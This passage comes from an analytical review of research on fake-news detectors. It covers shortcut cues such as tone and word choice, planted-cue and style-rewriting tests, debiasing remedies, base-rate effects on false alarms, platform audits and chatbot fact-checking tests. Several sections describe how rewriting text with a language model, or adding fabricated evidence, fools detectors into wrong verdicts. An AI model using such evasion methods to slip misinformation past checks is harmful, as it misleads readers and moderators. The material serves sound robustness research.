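Verma could test the ISOT detectors only on shifts already in the data, such as new topics and later dates. Researchers can also create a shift by pairing a cue with one label in the training data and the opposite label in the test data, so that a detector that relies on the cue gives wrong answers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with seven detectors and 16 datasets in *Truth over Tricks*, and then looked for a remedy.

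Two of the seven are general-purpose language models, Mistral and Llama 3, which the team asked whether each text was true. BERT and DeBERTa are language models whose embeddings feed a small trained classifier. The other three, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, use techniques meant to make a classifier ignore irrelevant features. Fourteen of the datasets already existed, including PHEME, Twitter15 and GossipCop. The team built the other two by turning question-and-answer pairs into statements with either the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

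### Reversing a cue that is already there

The first test uses differences that the datasets already contain. The team sorted each text by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They then chose the training and test texts by combining these categories with the labels. For sentiment, the training data paired true texts with a negative tone and false texts with a positive one, and the test data was meant to do the opposite. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size. These are some of DeBERTa's results for sentiment:

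| Dataset | Test texts | Accuracy, random training sample | Accuracy, sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 29 | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Twitter15 | 20 | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 26 | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| COCO | 50 | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| AntiVax | 51 | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Kaggle2 | 44 | 100% | 100% |
| GossipCop | 21 | 47.6% | 57.1% |

With four cues and 16 datasets there are 64 such comparisons. DeBERTa's accuracy fell in 47 of them, rose in seven and stayed the same in nine. (In the last one, the control got nothing right.)

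The test sets contain only 2 to 92 texts. The drop on PHEME, from 26 correct answers to 9, is too large to be luck, but the rise on GossipCop comes from only two texts. For style, COCO has two test texts, so its rise from 50% to 100% comes from a single answer. The team ran each experiment five times and reported the best run. With two texts, a detector that guesses will get both right in at least one of five runs about 76% of the time.

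The mix of labels is a bigger problem. PHEME has 144 true texts with a negative tone and 39 false texts with a positive one, so a training set drawn from these texts is about 79% true. A detector that learned only that most texts are true would also do badly on a test set made up mostly of false ones.

The published sizes suggest that the sentiment test sets are missing their positive true texts and contain almost only false ones. Each test set should hold about a fifth of the eligible texts. For AntiVax that would be 92 texts, 48 of them negative and false and the rest positive and true, but the actual test set has 51. For COCO it would be 66, 51 of them negative and false, but the actual test set has 50. The missing texts would explain why BERT's control got 0 of 16 texts right on a dataset called FakeNews, since a detector that always gives the same answer can score zero only if every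 text has the other label. The first test therefore can't distinguish reliance on tone from a tendency to give the more common answer.

### Planting a cue

The second test avoids that problem by changing the texts but not the balance of labels. The team had Llama 3 rewrite every text in contrasting versions with the same content, such as a positive and a negative one. The training set used one version for all the true texts and the other for all the false ones, and the test set swapped them. The team repeated this with the roles exchanged and averaged the results. The table shows average accuracy over the 16 datasets, in per cent.

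| Planted cue | Mistral (prompted) | Llama 3 (prompted) | BERT | DeBERTa | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 51.9 | 52.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Formal or informal tone | 54.3 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| Simple or complex words | 54.3 | 56.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| Young or elderly author | 54.5 | 53.8 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 |

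In the last row, Llama 3 was bad at imitating young and elderly authors, and three experts could not tell the two versions apart, although they could easily do so for tone and word choice. Accuracy fell by only about five points, so rewriting alone lowers accuracy only slightly, and the collapse requires a cue that shows up in the text. Accuracy also changed little when the team trained and tested detectors on rewritten texts whose style was unrelated to the label. The rewriting mostly preserved the facts too. When experts judged whether two texts described the same fact, they were right 91.2% of the time.

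Accuracy of 6.4% is much worse than guessing, which means that the detector was picking up the cue very reliably and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. We can make a rough estimate of how often. Suppose DeBERTa follows the cue on a share $r$ of the texts, and judges the rest as well as it did without any planted cue. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=0.802\,(1-r)$$

which gives $r=0.92$ for word choice and $0.76$ for sentiment. Another experiment supports this reading. After training on data with planted sentiment, DeBERTa was up to 26.7% more accurate on two ordinary sentiment-classification datasets, although nobody had given it sentiment labels.

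### What a worst case proves

In the planted data, the cue matches the label in every training text, so a model can't learn from these texts to separate the cue from veracity. The same is true of house style in ISOT. Wan and colleagues call this setting an extreme situation. In another experiment on AntiVax, they replaced some of the training texts with ones that paired cue and label as the test set does, and accuracy rose sharply as the share of these texts grew.

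Tone predicts the label better in some real corpora than in others. In PHEME, 51% of the negative texts and 35% of the positive ones are false, so a detector trained on the unmodified corpus would gain little by learning tone. In AntiVax, the figures are 81% and 22%, which makes tone a strong cue.

The planted test shows that trained detectors will drop whatever gave them 80% accuracy when a more predictive surface cue is available. It also shows that the three detectors built to resist irrelevant features do little better than the others. But it doesn't show how much a detector trained on an ordinary corpus depends on tone, because none of the detectors were trained on one. The 6.4% accuracy also doesn't predict accuracy in use. If word choice had nothing to do with truth in use, about half the texts would follow the pairing of word choice and label seen in training. A detector that got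 nearly all of those right, and 6.4% of the others, would be right about 53% of the time, which makes it useless but not systematically wrong.

To measure how much detectors rely on a shortcut after ordinary training, researchers have to leave the training data alone and change only the test texts. Tahmasebi and colleagues, whose LLaMA experiment was discussed under emotional wording, also did this with trained detectors. They made the true test articles negative and the false ones positive. The macro-F1 of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact articles and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. These drops of 16 to 22 points are a more realistic estimate of how tone affects such detectors than the 61 points that DeBERTa lost with planted sentiment. Even these may be too high, since some of the negative rewrites changed quotations. *Leveraging LLM-Generated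 Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, a 2026 paper, rewrites test articles in the same way and acknowledges that in real life the emotional framing and the facts may change together.

### Are prompted models immune?

Mistral's and Llama 3's scores hardly changed in the planted test, and Wan and colleagues conclude that such models are robust to shortcuts. There are three reasons to doubt this. The models never trained on the planted data, so they had no chance to learn the cue. The averaging also hides any bias they already had. If a model tends to call negative texts false, it will do better when the false texts are negative and worse when the true texts are, and the average will barely change. Finally, the models' scores had little room to fall, since they started at 54% and 59% on data where guessing gets about half right.

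Results are very different when the rewriting always pushes in the same direction. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested versions of LLaMA 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, without any training, on three datasets. The test sets came from earlier work in which a language model had rewritten true articles in the style of a tabloid (the *National Enquirer* or the *Sun*) and false ones in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*. The models kept only 56% to 69% of their original accuracy. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the most damaging rewrites pushed accuracy significantly below 50%. On the LUN dataset, for example, LLaMA 3 fell from 86.9% to 37.1%. Its confidence stayed about the same, so a person using it to decide which verdicts to check would have had no warning.

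The rewritten true articles probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. On LUN, LLaMA 3 was right about 37% of the time when the true articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and 59% when they imitated the *Sun*, whichever respectable outlet the false ones imitated. Half the test set is true, so a 22-point difference overall means roughly 44 points on the true articles. The rewriting prompt asked only for a publisher's style and did not tell the model to keep the facts. A language model imitating a tabloid may invent details, so "fake" may sometimes be the correct label. Singh, Goyal and Sharma also point out that odd texts might make the detectors worse at any task, and suggest checking this by having the detectors classify the same rewrites by topic.

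All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on legitimate news articles from GossipCop. The rate at which DeepSeek wrongly flagged stories was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8.8 points. The other two models showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a hard-news style made only small and inconsistent differences. These models therefore seem less sensitive to style than the older ones, but two of them still treat entertainment news as suspicious. An instruction to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news cut DeepSeek's false positives by about half but did little for GPT-5.2.

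Another weakness of newer models involves evidence rather than wording. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) took false items from the same 16 datasets that Wan and colleagues used, selecting 250 that GPT-4.1 could identify as false. It found that fabricated evidence made models more likely to judge them true.

### Rewriting the texts

A language model that can plant a cue may also be able to remove one. In SMF, the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, a language model rewrites every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in use. The model paraphrases the text, summarises its facts without sentiment or intonation, or makes its tone neutral. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy in per cent.

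| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Young or elderly author | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |

The relative gains are large, up to 838% for one of the other detectors, because the starting points are so low. The best absolute figure for DeBERTa with a visible cue is 56.9%, and most of the others are no better than guessing. By the rough formula above, the factual summary reduces the share of texts on which DeBERTa follows planted sentiment from 76% to 43%. Combining remedies helps further. On AntiVax, neutralising the tone gave 44.8% against planted sentiment, and adding a summary raised it to 69.2%.

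The test also favours the remedy somewhat. The paraphrasing instruction is identical to one the team used to plant cues, so the texts may be unusually easy to restore. Where there was no visible cue to remove, as in the last row, rewriting lowered performance by two to five points. Rewriting can also remove the words that make a claim false. For example, a summary that turned "growth is never below zero" into "growth is rarely below zero" would make a false statement much more defensible.

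AdSent, a remedy from Tahmasebi and colleagues, neutralises the tone of every article and then fine-tunes LLaMA-3.1-8B on the results. On neutralised test articles it reached a macro-F1 of 87.8 on PolitiFact and 78.3 on GossipCop. It also did better than SheepDog on articles rewritten in the style of particular publishers, which SheepDog was trained specifically to handle. But SheepDog is based on RoBERTa, a much smaller model, and the experiments don't include LLaMA fine-tuned on unaltered articles, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from neutral training texts and how much from the larger model.

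### Reweighting and subtraction

Another approach leaves the texts alone and changes how much each one counts. Schuster and colleagues, who found the telltale phrases in FEVER, gave every training claim $i$ an extra weight $\alpha_i\geq 0$. For a phrase $j$ and a label $c$, they calculated the share of the phrase's total weight that belongs to claims with that label:

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\in i,\;y_i=c}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\,j\in i}(1+\alpha_i)}$$

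They then chose the weights that made the largest of these shares as small as possible, added up over all phrases, with a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_j \max_c\, b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

Reweighting cut the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%, close to the third expected if the phrase carried no information. If the refuted claims kept a weight of 1, the others would each need a weight of about 9 to bring the share down to 35%.

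Training then multiplies each claim's loss by its weight. On the test pairs in which no phrase predicts the label, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, where guessing gets 50%. On ordinary FEVER data it fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. A simpler model, ESIM, gained 3.4 points on the balanced pairs and lost 4.8 on the ordinary data. Some loss is expected, since the phrases do predict the labels in FEVER. The small gain is more disappointing. The weights reduce each phrase's correlation with the label separately, so a combination of phrases may still predict it, and a few heavily weighted claims can introduce new patterns.

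It is also possible to let the detector learn the shortcut and subtract it afterwards. *Bias Mitigation for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection by Causal Intervention* (2022) does this for detectors that read a claim together with evidence. The detector trains as usual. In use, it makes one prediction from the claim and its evidence and another, called the counterfactual prediction, after the evidence has been altered. The final score is the difference:

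$$s = f(\text{claim},\text{evidence})-f(\text{claim},\text{altered evidence})$$

In an invented example, a claim containing "did not" scores 2.0 for "false" with its evidence and 1.8 with the altered evidence, so the wording accounts for 1.8 and the evidence adds only 0.2. If the evidence had clearly refuted the claim, the difference would have been much larger. The paper reports that the method works on several datasets from which the bias had been removed.

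The subtraction cancels only the effect of the claim's wording, which is the same in both predictions. Some detectors learn cues from the evidence alone, as Hansen and colleagues found with search snippets. Altering the evidence removes such a cue from the second prediction but not from the first, so it remains in the final score. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) addresses this by training the detector against cues from both the claim and the evidence.

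### Separating stable parts of a conversation

Detectors that use replies and reposts need a different treatment, because their cues lie in how people respond. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, in *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, treat a post and its replies as a graph, in which each post is a node and each reply a link. Their detector, CSDA, works in four steps:

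1. A neural network gives each node and link a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the part that would look similar for any subject. The rest of the graph is the "biased" part, which reflects a particular topic or event.
2. Two separate networks turn the two parts into embeddings.
3. During training, one classifier learns to predict the label from the stable part. Another receives both parts, with the biased parts shuffled between posts, which pushes topic-specific patterns out of the stable part.
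4. In use, the detector looks only at the stable part.

After training on tweets about other subjects, CSDA was right on 71.3% of tweets about COVID-19, compared with 46.8% for BiGCN, an ordinary detector that uses the same kind of graph. But RoBERTa-IRM, which reads only the text and trains for stability in a different way, reached 70.3%. Results varied by three to four points between runs with different random seeds, so the one-point gap doesn't show that CSDA is better than RoBERTa-IRM. CSDA had a clear lead in other settings. The largest was on COVID-19 tweets after training on posts from the Chinese network Weibo, where CSDA scored 69.7% and the best alternative 62.1%. The paper's headline gain of up to 12.23% is this difference as a percentage of the lower score.

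Gong and colleagues' use of "causal" assumes that a claim's truth shapes part of the response to it in the same way everywhere, and that their training can find that part from posts on a single platform. One of their own examples raises doubts. Under a false post about COVID-19 and flu, a comment suggesting travel health cards scored 0.514, while one citing South Korea's testing and death rate scored 0.393. They also found that detectors trained on long, narrow chains of replies did badly on COVID-19 misinformation, which spread in short, wide bursts.

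### Many publishers with rough labels

Kishi and colleagues added training data instead of changing the method. They trained BERT both on single corpora and on each corpus combined with the roughly 408,000 training articles of NELA-GT-2019, each labelled by its publisher's reliability. With the added articles, macro-F1 rose by an average of 27.0 points on other corpora and fell by 0.7 on the original training corpus.

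They also tried ignoring the publishers' labels and using the NELA articles only to train BERT to make stable predictions under small changes to the input. This helped a little within each corpus (by 0.7 points) but could lower scores on other corpora. The macro-F1 of a model trained on the Kaggle corpus fell from 0.816 to 0.616 on ISOT. Kishi and colleagues suggest that the method spreads the bias of the labelled corpus, because it extends whatever the model has already learned to the new articles.

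The first result looks like a success for mixing large, rough data with small, careful data, but the small corpora seem to have contributed nothing. Averaged over the same six tests on other corpora, the published scores are:

| Training | Average macro-F1 on other corpora |
|---|---|
| One small corpus | 0.463 |
| One small corpus plus NELA with publishers' labels | 0.733 |
| NELA with publishers' labels only | 0.744 |
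| No training (prompted LLaMA 3.1) | 0.707 |

Training on the large corpus alone worked as well as training on the combination, and an untrained language model came close. The gain may also come partly from recognising more publishers, since any corpus with plenty of news-agency copy labelled "reliable" would help a detector on ISOT, even if the detector had learned nothing about truth.

### Why one cue replaces another

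As Verma's ablations suggested, a detector that loses one cue can fall back on the next, and a remedy that targets one cue can cause the same shift. Suppose that in some corpus angry wording gives 80% accuracy, a publisher's style 75% and length 70%. If a developer neutralises the wording, the detector can switch to style, and its accuracy on a test set from the same corpus falls by only five points. The developer might easily take the 75% as proof that the detector now judges content.

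SheepDog's training data includes each article in both respectable and sensational styles, so style no longer predicts the label. This did not protect it from a closely related cue, tone. On ordinary GossipCop articles its macro-F1 was 77.1, but it fell to 39.6 when Tahmasebi and colleagues made the tone of the test articles neutral. It then flagged 96% of the false articles but also 93% of the true ones.

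*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that detectors of fake news and sarcasm in three languages also use text length as a shortcut, and recommends checking that accuracy holds up when length is controlled. Different models may rely on different shortcuts, so a remedy designed around one model's shortcuts could miss another's. *UNMASK* had a language model propose surface patterns in a corpus of sentence pairs, then edited each pattern out to see whether the classifier's answer changed. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had the same training data.

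*UNMASK* then uses the confirmed patterns to build a balanced set of examples and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on a test designed to expose one of the shortcuts. Rebalancing did not help on a sentiment task where *UNMASK* found no pattern that the model relied on, so it makes sense to confirm that a model uses a shortcut before trying to correct it. None of these tests involved misinformation.

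Balancing many cues at once quickly requires more data than most corpora have. Ten yes-or-no cues combined with two labels make 2,048 groups, and most corpora would have no examples in many of them. *UNMASK* balances each cue separately and pools the results, so combinations of cues can still predict the label.

A text-only detector may also have no better cues to use once the shortcuts are removed. Wan and colleagues tried to remove the usual cues from the start by building two datasets in which a true statement and its false counterpart differ only in the answer, such as the date of the last Moon landing. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these datasets.

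## What the shortcuts do when a detector is used

On new ISOT topics, where about 12% of the articles were fake, Verma's linear classifier had 95% recall, a 5.5% false-positive rate and 70% precision. Most real streams of posts contain a much smaller share of misinformation, and there the same detector would do much worse even if neither error rate changed. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

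$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

With $R=0.95$ and $F=0.055$, 100,000 texts give these results:

| Share of texts that are false | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11,400 | 4,840 | 70% |
| 2.4% | 2,280 | 5,368 | 30% |
| 1% | 950 | 5,445 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,495 | 2% |

The second row uses the share of fake items in the working detection system on which Zhu and colleagues tested their method. The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows because nearly all the texts in each are legitimate. At a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of legitimate texts for half its flags to be correct, and only about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

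### Who gets the false alarms

A shortcut concentrates a detector's mistakes on people whose writing or background happens to match the cue, whereas random mistakes would put every honest writer at the same small risk. As an invented example, suppose a detector relies on angry wording to judge 100,000 posts, 1% of which are false. Of the legitimate posts, 5% are angry, compared with 30% of the false ones.

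| | Angry posts | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,970 (60%) | 2,475 (2.6%) | 5,445 (5.5%) |
| False | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 650 | 950 |
| Precision | 9% | 21% | 15% |

The last column matches the 1% row of the previous table, so a developer who looked only at the totals would see nothing unusual. Anger is a real cue here, since angry posts are false nearly eight times as often as the others (5.7% against 0.7%). But a flag on an angry post is correct less than half as often as a flag on any other post.

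The mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who collects five flags in 20 posts. An honest writer whose posts each have a 5.5% chance of being wrongly flagged has about a 0.4% chance of suspension. An honest writer who always writes angrily, and whose posts each have a 60% chance of being wrongly flagged, will almost certainly be suspended.

A detector that relies on emotional wording may wrongly flag people who correct falsehoods, whose tweets Choi found to be slightly angrier than the misinformation they opposed. One that relies on speaker records may wrongly flag people with a bad record who are telling the truth. A detector that treats any figure as suspicious would put reporters and officials who cite statistics at risk, but the evidence that such detectors exist is much weaker.

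### Error rates on real claims

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to test whether people on X post less misinformation after a Community Note has corrected them. GPT-5.4 mini scored about 2.6 million posts from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), without web search. To validate the scores, the researchers ran the same prompt on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had checked, with both GPT-5.4 mini and the full-sized GPT-5.4.

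| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, "true" claims | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Average score, "mostly true" | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Average score, "mostly false" | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Average score, "false" | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for "misleading" | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| False and mostly false claims caught | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| True and mostly true claims recognised | 52.2% | 65.7% |

At its threshold, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged about 96 of the 201 true or mostly true claims. Its precision was still about 95%, but only because nine in ten of the claims were false. Its accuracy was 88.6%, lower than the 90.7% it would have reached by calling every claim false. The team set each threshold using the scores of these same claims, so results on new claims could be somewhat worse.

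The 48% false-positive rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary posts. PolitiFact's true claims are mostly ones that somebody had reason to doubt, and a post about the weather should be easier to clear. But true claims that sound doubtful most need protection from a detector's mistakes, and the model did little better than chance on them.

These figures don't show why the model made its mistakes. It may have leaned towards "false" in general, or been influenced by the speaker, a number in the claim or the tone. Chuai and colleagues didn't break the errors down by any of these. They had run sentiment and toxicity classifiers on the posts they collected, and could have run them on the PolitiFact claims too.

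### Audits of platforms

Few audits of the systems that platforms run have been published, and the clearest one involving a shortcut is several years old. For *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022) collected 41,583 TikTok videos with pandemic-related hashtags and recorded which ones carried a warning label. Labels appeared on 99% of the videos tagged #coronavirus and 98% of those tagged #pfizervaccine, but on 23% of those tagged #mrna and 10% of those tagged #mask. They conclude that TikTok probably chose which videos to label by their hashtags.

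They then watched a random sample of 222 videos about COVID-19. About 83 (37.3%) were harmless but had a label, and about 17 (7.7%) contained misinformation or other harmful content but had no label. At most 205 of the 222 can have been harmless, so the false-positive rate was at least 40%. Of another 143 videos that had nothing to do with COVID-19, 33 had a COVID-19 label.

This is a metadata shortcut on a real platform, although it may have been a hand-written rule rather than something a classifier learned. The labels did less harm than removing the videos would have, since they only pointed viewers to information about the disease or vaccines. TikTok may never have meant them as judgments about individual videos.

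No comparable audit seems to exist for numbers or emotional wording, perhaps partly because platforms often leave the verdict to people. In the EU, Meta has independent fact-checkers rate content as false, partly false, altered or missing context. According to EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, Meta shows posts rated false to fewer people but doesn't delete them. Software can still influence which posts the fact-checkers see, and a shortcut in that software would be hard to spot from outside.

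Appeals give a partial view of the mistakes. EU users can challenge platforms' decisions before an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between November 2024 and August 2025, more than three quarters of its rulings went against the platform. This share isn't an error rate for misinformation detectors, because the cases include hate speech and suspended accounts, people appeal mainly when they think a decision is wrong, and the user won by default if the platform didn't send the content.

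The public evidence on chatbots is mostly individual cases. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok, X's chatbot, had dismissed a genuine police video of a London rally as footage of a 2020 protest. Full Fact notes that no independent body systematically evaluates these tools in the public interest, and it is building its own benchmark.

### When writers drop the cue

Once a writer knows the cue, it can be very easy to avoid. In 2021, a TikTok user could probably have escaped the COVID-19 label most of the time by writing #mrna instead of #pfizervaccine. Changing an article's tone used to take more effort, but a language model can now make it neutral in seconds. In tests by Tahmasebi and colleagues, this was often enough to turn a correct "fake" verdict into "real".

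In *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper, Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami expect this kind of adaptation to be normal. They argue that a detector trained on data only a few months old can become ineffective, and that language models let people imitate the style of credible news outlets.

The other two cues are harder to give up. Someone with a bad speaker record has to find a new name or account, which is easy for an anonymous poster and nearly impossible for a senator. Removing a figure from a claim is a one-word edit, but it may make the claim less convincing.

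When liars adapt to a detector, honest writers are hurt too, because they have no reason to think about the detector. Suppose deliberate liars learn to write calmly, so that recall drops from 95% to 50%, while people who angrily correct false claims write as before. At a base rate of 1%, precision falls from 15% to 8%. The detector still flags almost as many posts, and most of the posts it no longer flags are misinformation.

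There is little direct evidence of people adapting. Chuai and colleagues followed 19,854 accounts and found no overall change in posting after a correction. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand published 10.2% more posts afterwards. Their misleading posts increased clearly only in the category that was neither political nor highly toxic, by 11.9%. Chuai and colleagues suggest that these accounts may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, because Community Notes contributors pay a lot of attention to politics, but say their data can't confirm this. They also used GPT-5.4 mini to count misleading posts, so the error rates described above apply.

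### Harms that accuracy hides

Aïmeur and colleagues argue that researchers compete on accuracy without considering the effects of detectors' mistakes. A wrong classification may silence a minority or dissenting view, or let a false health claim through to people who will act on it.

They argue that a detector can score well by catching political fakes while missing rare medical ones, which matter more to vulnerable readers, and that a detector that associates certain writing styles with fake news may suppress legitimate writers who use them. They add that a detector that uses information about a story's audience judges the readers instead of the content, although the truth of a claim about vaccines doesn't depend on who reads it. They also say developers owe an explanation to the outlets they label and to the users who rely on the labels.

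One proposal is that design should begin with whether a detector benefits society and treat technical performance as a means to that end. The example given is an imagined platform whose detector is over 95% accurate but was trained on copyrighted text without permission, is biased against non-Western outlets, and in some regions helps the authorities suppress posts about protests.

The paper doesn't measure any of these harms, and the 95% platform is hypothetical. The clearest measurement of uneven errors is Bozarth and Budak's comparison of credible conservative and liberal sites. Aïmeur and colleagues also give detectors too much credit when they write that technical capability is no longer the main issue, because the high scores mostly come from test sets drawn from the training corpus. A detector that wrongly flags a whole group because of its style is unfair and inaccurate for the same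 reason, so measuring accuracy for each group would reveal a good part of the harm they describe.

### Sorting a queue instead of removing posts

A detector this weak can still be useful to a fact-checker. At a base rate of 1%, a desk that reads 300 posts a day would find about three false ones by picking at random, and about 45 by picking from posts flagged by the version with 95% recall and 15% precision.

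If a platform instead removed flagged posts automatically, the same figures mean it would delete 5,445 legitimate posts to get rid of 950 false ones, or 5.7 for each. That is worth doing only if leaving up one false post does more harm than deleting nearly six legitimate ones. In the example with angry wording, the platform would delete 9.9 legitimate posts for each false one among the angry posts and 3.8 among the rest. A platform willing to delete at most six legitimate posts for each false one would have to exempt angry posts, if it knew the breakdown.

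The scores from Chuai and colleagues fit this use better than the verdicts do. For both models, the average score rises with each step from "true" to "false", so the scores could help order a list even though no threshold separates the groups cleanly.

Using a detector to rank claims for review doesn't remove its shortcuts. Calmly worded falsehoods go to the bottom of the queue, where nobody reads them, so fact-checkers never learn that they missed them. The ranking should also depend on how much harm a claim could do, not only on the probability that it is false. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, researchers from the charity and the University of Westminster examined 112 false or misleading items made or altered with AI. They judged that 46 (41%) could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little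 or no such potential.

A better order would rank posts by expected harm, which is the probability that a post is false multiplied by the harm it would do if it were. A calm post about a claimed cancer cure, with a 10% chance of being false and ten units of potential harm, scores 1.0. A furious celebrity rumour with a 60% chance of being false and one unit of potential harm scores 0.6, so the desk should read it second. A detector trained only on true and false labels estimates the probability but not the harm.

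### Assistants that search for evidence

Many people now ask a chatbot with web access instead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

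Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, meaning that they challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. They failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches (15%). These rates aren't quite comparable, because a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either.

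This is encouraging, but every story in the test was false. A chatbot that answered "no, that's propaganda" to any question would have scored 100%. The test measures something close to recall, not false positives. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) has the same limitation. It covers 11 chatbots and ten false claims, which they repeated more than 28% of the time.

Web search helps models partly by giving them access to answers that fact-checkers have already published. When DeVerna and colleagues turned on web search for two GPT models from early 2025, macro-F1 rose by 0.35 for one and 0.50 for the other, and 44% and 46% of their answers, respectively, linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Abu-Fadel describes a similar pattern in work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker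 had covered, compared with 76% of those that none had covered.

When no fact-check exists, an assistant has more need of other cues, such as who published the claim. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. The source is useful to know, and the lack of audited data is a good reason for doubt, but an assistant that simply distrusted state media would give much the same reply if the number were right. This is close to how a detector uses a speaker's record, except that the user can see the reasoning and check the sources.

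None of these tests shows whether the assistants rely on the three proxies. DeVerna and colleagues named the speaker in every prompt and told the models that the name was there to help, but didn't test the claims without it. NPR varied how the question was framed but not the speaker, the figures or the emotional tone of the claim. The closest hint that surface features matter is a *Nature* study, described by NPR, in which models spoke more favourably of China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

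A proper test would not be hard to build. It could start with 100 true and 100 false claims that no fact-checker has covered. Each claim would have a plain version and three altered ones: one credited to a speaker with a poor record, one with a correct figure added, and one in angry language. That makes 800 questions per assistant, compared with NPR's 30. The researchers would also have to save the pages each search returned, because an angry question may bring up different websites from a calm one. If the verdict changed, the saved pages would help show whether the assistant had reacted to the tone or read different evidence.
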